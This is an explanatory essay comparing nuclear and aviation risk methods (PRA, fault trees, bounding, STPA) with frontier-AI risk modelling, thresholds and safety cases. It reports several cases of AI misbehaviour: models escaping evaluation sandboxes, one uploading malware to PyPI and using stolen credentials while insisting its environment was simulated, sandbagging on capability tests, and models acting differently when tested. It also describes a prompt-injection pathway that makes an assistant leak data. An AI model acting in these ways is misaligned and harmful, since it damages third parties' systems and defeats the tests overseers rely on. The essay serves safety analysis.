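Bounding requires the least information. To size a containment for the largest pipe break, an engineer needs the pipe's diameter, the water's pressure and some physics, but no failure rates. The containment also protects against causes that nobody listed, provided their effects are no worse than those of the pipe break, as happened with the hydrogen burn at Three Mile Island. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, compare this to lifeboats, which a shipbuilder can provide without predicting everything that might sink the ship.

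But there has to be a worst case to find, and tsunamis, unlike pipe breaks, have no obvious upper limit.

Calling one accident the worst also assumes that people can rank accidents on a single scale. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, explain why this is often impossible. They draw risk as a curve showing how often accidents cause at least a given amount of harm. If one design has more small accidents and another has more large ones, the curves cross and neither is simply riskier. The demands on safety equipment are similarly hard to rank because large and small pipe breaks need different pumps.

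Equipment that protects against one accident can cause another. In 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Analysts therefore have to examine protective equipment as a possible cause of accidents.

### Missing branches

Garrick (2018), in *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, considers incompleteness the leading criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He thinks much of this incompleteness is a choice, because analysts know how to include more but regulations do not require it. The omission of floods from Fukushima's PRA fits this description. An owner can fix such a gap by paying for a bigger study, but accidents that nobody has imagined are harder to address.

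People are also bad at noticing what a list leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment on this they published in 1978. They showed college students a fault tree of reasons a car might not start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

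Other students saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. If they had noticed the omission, they would have assigned the missing failures to "other." The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

| Group | "Other," full tree | "Other," pruned tree | "Other," if they had noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, without starting, ignition and mischief | 8% | 14% | 47% |
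| Students, without battery, fuel and engine | 8% | 23% | 61% |
| Mechanics, without starting, ignition and mischief | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The students mostly spread the missing failures over the branches they could see. In the first pruned group, for example, the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. A second study found the same, and also that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start. The second finding is more worrying for PRA because it suggests that omitting a branch lowers people's estimate of the total risk as well as distorting the shares.

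Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing failures as the students, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 40% of those failures to "other," compared with 16% for students who saw the same pruned tree. But there were only 29 mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

The participants had even been warned in the instructions that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. But they were judging someone else's tree, whereas a PRA team may spend months building its own and looking for gaps. The result therefore applies better to a commissioner reading a PRA than to the analysts who wrote it. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible explanations: that the missing causes do not come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people find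 the tree credible. If credibility matters, an official-looking analysis could make its own gaps harder to notice.

### A category for unlisted accidents

Kaplan and Garrick respond to the problem of completeness by adding a category called "other" to the N kinds of accident that analysts have identified. This category, number N + 1, includes everything the analysts have not thought of. The list is then logically complete, and the objection about unknown accidents becomes a question about what frequency to assign to "other".

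One proposal uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to estimate the chance of an accident that analysts have not listed. The evidence is that no such accident has happened yet, because analysts would have added it to their list if it had.

With invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks unlisted accidents happen either once in 1,000 reactor-years or once in 100,000, and considers the two rates equally likely. The plants then run for 4,000 reactor-years without one. The chance of that record is e⁻⁴, or 1.8%, at the higher rate and 96.1% at the lower one. The probability of the higher rate is now

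0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.961) = 0.019, or about 2%.

The average estimate falls from about 5×10⁻⁴ to 3×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, so the evidence has taught the analyst a lot.

The same record is much weaker evidence about rarer accidents. If the two candidate rates are one in 10,000 and one in a million, the record has a 67% chance of occurring under the first and a 99.6% chance under the second. It therefore lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 40%, and the average estimate only from 5×10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻⁵. The resulting estimate is almost as high as the median core damage frequency in recent American PRAs, and it comes mainly from the analyst's initial guess.

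The evidence is also flawed. If analysts add every surprise to the list as soon as it happens, the "other" category will always contain no accidents, however often surprises occur. It would be fairer to count the accidents that were not on the list when they happened.

Kaplan and Garrick also point out that any alternative to nuclear power has unlisted accidents of its own, so an incomplete list of accidents is not by itself a reason to reject reactors. This is a good answer for a government choosing between energy sources, but it is less helpful to a regulator who must decide whether one plant's core damage frequency is below 10⁻⁴.

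### Links between failures, and data on parts

Analysts can include a link between two failures in a PRA only if they have noticed it. At Browns Ferry, the electrical cables for different safety systems ran too close together, and the 1975 fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. An analyst would have had to know both what the cables connected and where they ran to see that the systems depended on each other.

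Failure data on parts are most reliable when a design changes slowly, because past failures then involved similar parts and conditions. Where there are too few records, analysts rely on experts, who tend to be overconfident. According to Slovic and colleagues, when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. In one test, seven internationally known engineers estimated how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had in fact had a 50% chance and the engineers' errors had been independent, the chance of seven misses would have been less than 1%.

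Kaplan and Garrick argue that a lack of data is no reason to avoid probabilities. They use "probability" to mean a degree of belief, and argue that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same one. In practice, analysts do not reach this agreement. The two teams that analyzed American near misses differed by a factor of 30, and a presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, cites two evaluations in which PRA results varied by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

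The presentation also says that every accident its author has seen had a PRA showing it could not happen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who study accidents mostly see the PRAs that missed something. The Reactor Safety Study is a partial counterexample, because it had identified small leaks as a major risk before Three Mile Island.

### Severity and careful work in aviation

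Aviation engineers classify the effect of a failure before they know much about its causes. This is fairly easy for a familiar function such as wheel braking, but harder when a failure in one part of the airplane damages another. The designers of the DC-10 did not realize that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. In 1974 a DC-10 lost its cargo door near Paris and crashed, killing all 346 people aboard. Boeing later misjudged severity too, when it classified MCAS as "major".

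The second premise is that careful development keeps design errors rare. The evidence for this is good for programming errors and much weaker for errors in requirements. *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003) offers some reassurance about design errors at nuclear plants, citing an NRC study that found only 1% of the design-basis violations plants reported in 1998 had any safety significance. However, this figure includes only the errors that somebody found.

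### When every part works as designed

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) that older methods such as fault trees and standard PRA wrongly treat accidents as chains of component failures. Engineers then try to prevent the failures or put barriers between them. But she writes that an increasing number of accidents come from interactions between parts that are all working as designed. *STPA Primer* calls these component interaction accidents.

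Her main example is software, which can do exactly what its developers intended and still be unsafe. In an explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, features the developers had deliberately included in the control software made the reaction harder for operators to control.

A simpler, invented example is a pump whose software stops the motor when it gets too hot, to prevent damage. During an accident, hot steam fills the pump room. The software stops the main pump and its backup, as its requirements specify, and the reactor loses cooling even though neither the pumps nor the software has failed. Years of tests in a cool room would have given both pumps very low failure rates.

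Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Engineers first identify the states that the system must never enter, such as fuel without enough cooling water, and the limits on its behavior that would prevent them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands and receives feedback about their effects. The controller may be a program or a person, and Leveson extends the analysis to managers and company culture. Commands depend on the controller's model of the system's current state, so wrong or missing feedback can lead to an accident.

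Her method of hazard analysis is called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA. For each command, analysts consider whether it would be dangerous to leave it out, to give it at all, to give it at the wrong time, or to continue it too long or not long enough. In the pump example, the command to stop is harmless during a test but dangerous when the reactor needs water. The analysts then ask why the software might stop the pump then, and find that the software receives the motor's temperature but no information about the reactor. Engineers could add a signal that blocks the automatic stop during an emergency.

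An analysis like this can begin when the design is only a sketch. Leveson considers this a major advantage, because engineers often find safety problems so late that fixing them would be very expensive, and they then come under pressure to show that the existing design is acceptable.

The method also directs attention to people who act on misleading information, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. An analyst who had asked when stopping the emergency pumps would be dangerous, and what might lead a trained operator to stop them, would have been more likely to find this problem than one who looked only at how often pumps break.

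STPA can still miss scenarios, because an analyst who leaves a controller out of the diagram will miss the commands it gives. A fault-tree analyst who thought of the steam could also have included it, so STPA's advantage is that it prompts people to look. STPA also does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so a regulator with 200 scenarios gets little help in deciding which to fix first or when the system is safe enough.

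Leveson developed the theory behind the method, so she has an interest in its success. She writes that scientific comparisons with traditional tools are only beginning. Her objection is convincing, but there is still limited evidence that her alternative prevents more accidents.

### The defense of quantified assessment

Apostolakis had conceded much of this in 2003. He listed four things that quantitative assessments handled badly or not at all: human errors during an accident, software failures, safety culture, and errors in design and manufacturing. He praised analysts for not assigning software a failure rate on dubious assumptions. He thought engineers should deal with software by traditional means, such as extensive testing and using different programs for the same job.

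His defense is that responsible organizations never rely on quantified results alone. The traditional requirements still apply, so an assessment can be useful even if it is incomplete.

He gives two examples from outside the nuclear industry. A traditional analysis of the space shuttle's auxiliary power units had identified 313 failure scenarios and put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A quantitative assessment found that 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the vehicle or crew, and that two of these were not on the list. At the Tooele chemical weapons incinerator, an assessment made during construction found that vapors could build up and ignite in an airlock that fed a furnace. Engineers added a vent and limited how long anything could stay in the airlock.

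Critics often cite old estimates that the shuttle would fail as rarely as once in 100,000 flights. It had failed twice in 113 flights when Apostolakis wrote. He replies that a more careful assessment had put the rate between one in 230 and one in 76. The chance of two or more losses in 113 flights is about 44% at a rate of one in 76, about 9% at one in 230, and less than one in a million at one in 100,000. The more careful estimate is compatible with the record, although analysts made it after the first loss.

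Apostolakis argues that uncertainty does not make the results of a risk assessment useless, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone does the analysis. This is right, but a precise-looking number can still lead people to forget the uncertainty. He relies on independent experts to prevent this and would not let any assessment influence a decision until they had reviewed it.

In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid find insufficient evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Defenders of the method distinguish between good assessments and bad ones, but that helps only if reviewers can reliably tell them apart.

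Apostolakis's defense is strongest when an assessment adds a precaution, as it did at Tooele. If the analysis was wrong, the incinerator has an unnecessary vent. The defense is weaker when an assessment is used to remove a requirement, as under a cut-off frequency, because anything the assessment missed can then leave the plant unprotected. Nourbakhsh sensibly suggests relying on quantified assessment where the uncertainty and the stakes are low, and on traditional defense in depth where both are high.

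### Hazards that adapt

Attackers look for the weakest part of a defence, unlike natural hazards such as waves. If two generators each fail once in 100 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 demands. But someone who wants to cause a blackout and can reach both generators will destroy both, so a calculation based on chance failures is little help in estimating the risk of an attack.

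Regulators do not assign a frequency to attacks, mainly because there are few past attacks to count and their number depends on people's intentions, which can change quickly. It also depends on the defenses, because attackers who find one entrance guarded may try another or choose a different plant. People who try to misuse AI models can adapt in the same way. The Reactor Safety Study and the NRC's draft safety goals both left sabotage out, but Garrick would like a complete assessment to include something about sabotage and terrorism.

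The NRC uses a form of bounding for security. Its rule 10 CFR 73.1 describes a design-basis threat, the attacker that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. In the version adopted in 2007, the attackers at a power plant are well trained, willing to kill or die, and able to strike from several directions at once. They may have automatic weapons, explosives, vehicle bombs and help from an insider. The rule also covers cyberattacks. The NRC keeps the attackers' exact numbers and equipment secret, because real attackers who knew them could bring more. Design-basis accidents don't need this secrecy, because publishing the calculations doesn't change how a pipe breaks.

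A 2005 law requires the NRC to stage mock attacks at each power plant at least once every three years. Plant owners also use the logic of PRA, without its frequencies, to work out which combinations of equipment an attacker would have to disable to damage the core. They then plan their defenses to keep at least part of each combination working.

The design-basis threat, like the largest tsunami, has no natural upper limit. The NRC limits it to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defeat, and 10 CFR 50.13 excuses owners from defending against enemies of the United States. The limit therefore reflects how owners and the government divide the work of defense, and a worse attack may be quite possible.

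The NRC's 2007 design-basis threat did not include a deliberate airliner crash. In 2009 the NRC began requiring designers of new reactors to assume such a crash and show that the core would stay cooled or the containment would remain intact. Designers do not have to estimate how often a crash would happen.

Aviation also handles attacks separately. The FAA's system safety circular excludes sabotage from the outside events that applicants must consider, so the one-in-a-billion limit does not cover bombs or hijackers. Other FAA rules require large airliners to have a cockpit door that resists intruders and bullets, and a place to put a suspected bomb where it would do the least harm. These rules, too, apply regardless of how likely an attack is.

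A fixed definition of a threat can become outdated because attackers' capabilities change, whereas the largest pipe in a reactor built in 1974 is still the same size. Attackers today can buy cheap drones that hardly existed when the NRC wrote its 2007 rule.

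## Estimating the risk of frontier AI in numbers

Probabilistic risk assessment looks like a poor fit for frontier AI, because people who misuse AI models can adapt to defenses, and because the models are software, and aviation regulators decline to give software a failure rate. Some researchers want to use it anyway because they think current practice is worse. AI developers mostly test whether a model has a dangerous ability and add safeguards if it does. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, object that this does not measure risk, so nobody can tell how much the safeguards reduce the risk or whether they are enough. For example, a model that can write malicious software does no damage until somebody uses it, picks a target and gets past the target's defenses.

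### A PRA for AI, step by step

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) present the most detailed adaptation in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They turned their method into a spreadsheet workbook that assessors follow from a list of hazards to a report card.

The assessors start with a taxonomy of four main categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is what it knows, for example about weaknesses in software. Affordances are its means of acting on the world, such as internet access. Impact domains are what could be harmed: individuals, society or the biosphere. Each category is subdivided into aspects. For each aspect, the assessors consider what could go wrong if it were as strong as it could plausibly be while the others stayed the same. They look for harm from the system doing something well, such as helping a hacker, and from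 doing something badly, such as misjudging a financial market. More thorough assessments also examine pairs of aspects that are dangerous only in combination.

For each serious hazard, the assessors write out a risk pathway, the chain of steps from the system to the harm. In one example, an attacker plants a document with hidden instructions among the files that an AI assistant consults. The assistant retrieves the document while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to an outsider. Assessors can build these chains forward from a capability, as in an event tree, or backward from a harm, as in a fault tree.

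They then estimate the probability of each step, given the steps before it. With invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that a model can help with an attack on a power grid, a 2% chance that someone uses it for one this year if it can, and a 5% chance that the attack then succeeds and kills about 1,000 people. The probability of the whole pathway is

0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

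The assessors record the likelihood of one in 2,000 as a band. Most bands on the likelihood scale span a factor of ten, and this one, level 5, runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The severity scale has six levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths and have rough equivalents in money, jobs and environmental damage. A thousand deaths is level 3. A table converts the likelihood and severity levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and this pathway scores 4.

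The report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. A separate log records the assumptions and evidence behind every score. If assessors disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and estimate again. The team then keeps the highest estimate that remains.

### Differences from a reactor PRA

Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as analysts divide a reactor into pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modeling "a control system whose logic could spontaneously rewrite itself." Their probabilities therefore come from tests of the whole system and from expert judgment.

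The wide bands avoid false precision, but they hide changes that a nuclear regulator would care about. In the earlier diesel generator example, a longer repair time raised the plant's core damage frequency by 7%. A change of that size would usually leave an AI pathway in the same band.

Core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accident sequences, whereas the AI report card's score is based only on the worst one. Ten separate pathways like the grid attack would have a combined probability of about one in 200, which would score 5, but the report card would still show 4. Keeping the highest estimate makes each score more cautious but does not correct for the number of pathways.

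A reactor PRA can end with radiation doses and deaths among people living nearby, but analysts assessing AI have to trace harm through power grids, markets and governments, where the steps are much harder to estimate.

### SaferAI's model of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, most of the core team of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk-management organization, tried to produce actual numbers for cyberattacks. They modeled nine kinds of attack, including ransomware and the disruption of infrastructure. For each one, the expected damage per year is

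attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

They first used case studies and intelligence on past attacks to estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI. To get the chance of success, they divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods, and estimated the probability of completing each step.

Two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench, link the risk estimates to AI capability. Experts estimated how much each factor would change if attackers had an AI model with a given benchmark score. They gave a central estimate and a range, and a computer drew random values from the ranges to produce a spread of results for the whole attack.

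As an invented example, suppose that 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the chance of success to 3%, and the damage per success by 10%, the expected damage more than doubles to about $24 million a year, even though none of the individual changes is dramatic.

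In the models, the best AI systems of the time increased the total risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates rose significantly further for a future AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated one scenario in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and their ranges were wide. They disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Their estimates also varied more for harder benchmark tasks. To cover more scenarios, the team had language models play the part of experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The language models often predicted smaller increases than the humans and gave narrower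 ranges, which may only reflect overconfidence.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The finding that AI increased the risk in most scenarios is more believable than any dollar figure, but it is also based on judgment rather than a count of attacks.

Errors in the factors may also be related. Jackson, Raman and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. If each of the four factors in the example could be wrong by a factor of three, independent errors would make the total uncertain by a factor of about nine. If all four were too high or all too low by that much, the total would be wrong by a factor of 81, and the true figure could be about $300,000 or nearly $2 billion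 instead of $24 million.

### Thresholds for AI risk

A risk estimate is most useful to a regulator who has decided how much risk is too much. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, find that government agencies commonly set this limit in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and that companies must then show that they meet it. AI companies mostly govern themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer 7% for setting a risk tolerance, because its policy never stated a maximum probability and severity of harm. According to Jackson and colleagues, a 2025 California law defines an AI catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but sets no maximum frequency.

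Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, want companies and regulators to start setting such limits. A limit might cap how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of damage. But they consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a company may release a model. For now, they would use risk thresholds to help choose which capabilities should trigger safeguards, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities. The NRC uses its safety goals in a similarly indirect way.

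Other industries offer many numbers to copy. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post, lists limits from more than a dozen sets of rules, including the last two in this table:

| Risk | Limit | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failure condition in an airliner | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Each condition separately |
| Early death from an American reactor accident | 5×10⁻⁷ per year | An average person within a mile |
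| Death of a member of the public, British nuclear power | 10⁻⁴ per year | The most that is normally tolerable |
| Harm to the public from an American rocket launch | 10⁻⁴ per launch | Everyone exposed, added together |
| Sudden, widespread collapse of an American hospital | 10⁻⁷ per year | Each building |

Copying one of these limits for AI could go badly wrong. Suppose a regulator adopted the NRC's limit of 5×10⁻⁷ per year for each person's risk of death from AI. If 5,000 people live within a mile of a reactor, that limit allows an average of 0.0025 deaths a year among them. Applied to eight billion people, it allows an average of 4,000. It would also permit a one-in-two-million chance each year that everyone dies. An AI threshold would therefore need a separate limit on accidents that kill many people at once. Other industries show little agreement on what that limit should be. Koessler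 and colleagues cite a survey in which the limit for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ per year.

The regulator would also have to decide what to count. A 12-month limit could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. If each company counts only the risk its model adds to what competitors' models already make possible, every company may find its own contribution small.

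### Personal estimates of human extinction

Some AI researchers give a personal probability that AI will cause human extinction, often called "p(doom)." An estimate of 10% within ten years would mean a risk of death of about 1% a year for every person alive, roughly 100 times the British limit and 20,000 times the NRC's. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* argues that many people are too comfortable with odds like these, given how strictly governments limit risks to individual lives.

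Such an estimate is a probability in Kaplan and Garrick's sense, a degree of belief, but it did not come from a PRA and has no list of accident sequences or probability for each step. Another researcher who thinks the figure should be 0.1% cannot tell which step they disagree about, and an engineer cannot tell what to fix. The Atomic Energy Commission's poll of experts in the 1950s had the same weakness.

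A personal estimate can still be a reason for precaution. If the researcher's figure were 1,000 times too high, the true risk would be about 10⁻⁵ a year. That is still in the band where a British nuclear operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and that band was not designed for accidents that could kill everyone. But the figure alone cannot rule out a larger error.

### Missing scenarios, changing models and little data

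Jackson and colleagues based their paper partly on a workshop with 22 experts. Its authors include Murray, Wisakanto and others who build AI risk models, so its criticisms come from people who use the method.

The most basic problem with these estimates is that they are incomplete. Reactor analysts can start with a list of equipment, but a general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organizations do not list possible misuses systematically. Because any risk model covers only some of the ways to cause harm, the workshop's experts thought that many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. Cybersecurity has a shared catalog of attackers' methods, but Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent for biological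 weapons or loss of control over AI.

AI models also change much faster than reactors. Most AI risk models describe one likely attack against one set of defenses, but attackers and defenders both change their methods from month to month. The workshop's experts generally preferred to update an assessment after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, rather than only on fixed dates. They worried that too few people do this work for assessments to keep up.

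Evidence for estimating the risk of frontier AI is scarce. A benchmark can show that a model has an ability, but not how often people will use it to do harm. Once models can do every task in a benchmark, their scores stop rising even if the danger keeps rising. Incident reports often omit whether attackers used AI, and as more attackers use it, it becomes harder to estimate how much damage they would have done without it. There has also been no AI catastrophe to test the estimates against. Researchers can test individual steps in a pathway to harm, for example by measuring how much better novice hackers do with access to an AI model, but this does not test the whole pathway.

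Experts can fill some of the gaps, but few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons well. Language models are cheaper, but using them means relying on AI to estimate the danger of AI. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might detect what the estimates are for and bias them. Human estimates can also be biased. Koessler and colleagues expect companies facing a risk threshold to have an incentive to produce low figures, as GE had when it estimated the chance of a failed reactor shutdown.

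### Useful before it is accurate

The history of reactor PRA offers the best reply to these objections. The Reactor Safety Study's frequencies were very uncertain, but its ranking of weaknesses still showed engineers where to look. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that building a model of AI risk is useful even before anyone puts numbers in it, because it forces people to state their assumptions and shows where evidence is missing. Two models might also disagree about the total damage but agree that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another.

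This reply is a convincing reason to build the models and use them to choose which safeguards to add or which experiments to run. It is weaker for AI than for reactors, because the Reactor Safety Study could draw on records of how often valves and pumps fail. Even with those records, the study wrongly dismissed fires, so rankings of risks can be wrong too. Agreement between two models of AI risk would mean little if both relied on the same benchmarks and the same few experts.

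Deterministic rules also protected reactors while PRA was immature, and they applied whatever the study concluded. A government that approved AI models based on risk estimates alone would have no other protection if the estimates were wrong.

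## Capability limits, safety cases and the choice of method for frontier AI

When AI developers test a model for dangerous abilities, they compare the results with capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, lists such thresholds among the features that twelve developers' policies share.

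The table compares the thresholds in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT.

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI, "High" | OpenAI, "Critical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, replacing scarce world-leading specialists | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats | Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat without human help |
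| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or doubling the pace of progress | As useful as a capable engineering assistant for every researcher | Fully automated research, or a generation's progress in a fifth of the time |
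| Sabotage by the AI itself | Enough access and ability to make a later catastrophe much more likely | Under study | Under study |

None of these thresholds includes a frequency. Before OpenAI releases a model that reaches "High", it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be sufficient.

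Anthropic recommends that any developer that crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, but it does not promise to do so alone. Its first policy was stricter. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot make that argument.

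The AI laboratory Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In April 2026 it added a new kind, "tracked capability levels," in some areas (Google DeepMind (2025), in an updated post). A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities and report serious incidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues,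 2025) points out that the code also calls for modeling these risks. Developers may express their estimates in words or scores instead of probabilities, so either a full PRA or a much simpler analysis would satisfy that part of the code.

### Rating a model with its safeguards off

Developers often test for dangerous abilities with the safeguards switched off to learn what the model itself can do. This resembles the NRC's proposal to rate a reactor by its unmitigated dose. In both cases, the assessment leaves out protections that might fail and determines how much protection the system needs. Aviation's severity classes similarly determine how carefully a company must develop software.

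The dose calculation deliberately overstates the release, whereas a capability test can easily understate what a model can do. The testers may have used poor instructions or tools, or the model may have performed worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's framework suggests assuming a conservative upper bound if testers cannot overcome sandbagging. That is a safety margin in the nuclear sense, but nobody has a physical law for calculating it.

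In September 2026, OpenAI gave a model called Astra its first Critical rating for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks, partly because of early signs that Astra might reach this level, and had kept its largest run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers.

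The threshold therefore had consequences. But the 2025 framework did not specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, so OpenAI worked them out when Astra was already in development. It then decided for itself that they were good enough for release, whereas a reactor owner would need the NRC to agree.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, the company responsible for a system argues step by step, with evidence for each claim, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice grew out of British nuclear licensing, which Parliament introduced after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The operator has to argue that the plant is safe, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument.

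Anthropic's sabotage threshold shows what a safety case for AI might look like. The main claim is that the company's models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The company could support this claim with tests showing that a model cannot commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring that would stop an attempt, and evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive people. A model that recognizes tests and behaves differently in them would undermine both the tests and the evidence about deception. That would be a common-cause failure in the argument itself, so the three kinds of support are not fully independent layers of protection.

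Some developers have begun to use safety cases. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Google DeepMind requires safety case reviews before it releases models that reach certain thresholds or deploys them widely inside the company. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each level of capability brings new complexity.

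Touzet and colleagues argue that safety cases cannot replace risk modeling, because safety cases do not aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and harm. They would instead use risk modeling to provide evidence for safety cases. A safety case can contain a worst-case calculation, a probabilistic risk assessment, records of careful development, or all of these, so a regulator that requires safety cases still has to decide which evidence to accept.

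The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Outside reviewers can help check developers' safety arguments. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. In another review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but called several supporting claims weak. METR said it was more confident in that conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

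A few weeks without accidents are reassuring about common problems but provide almost no evidence about rare ones. Six weeks without an accident is still compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a rate of up to 26 accidents a year. The record may also be incomplete. In January 2026, an early version of the same model broke into real computer systems during a test, and Anthropic did not find out until August.

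### Break-ins during tests

Anthropic began searching its test records in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases the search found among about 141,000 test runs. Anthropic missed the January break-in during this search and found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

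In each test, a Claude model had to break into a machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their full ability.

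The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software comes from. To get the email address it needed for a PyPI account, the model had first tried to find money for a phone number. Fifteen real systems installed the software in less than an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to access a security company's database.

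Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but revised that view in September. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. METR has agreed to investigate independently, which matters because most of the published account comes from the company responsible.

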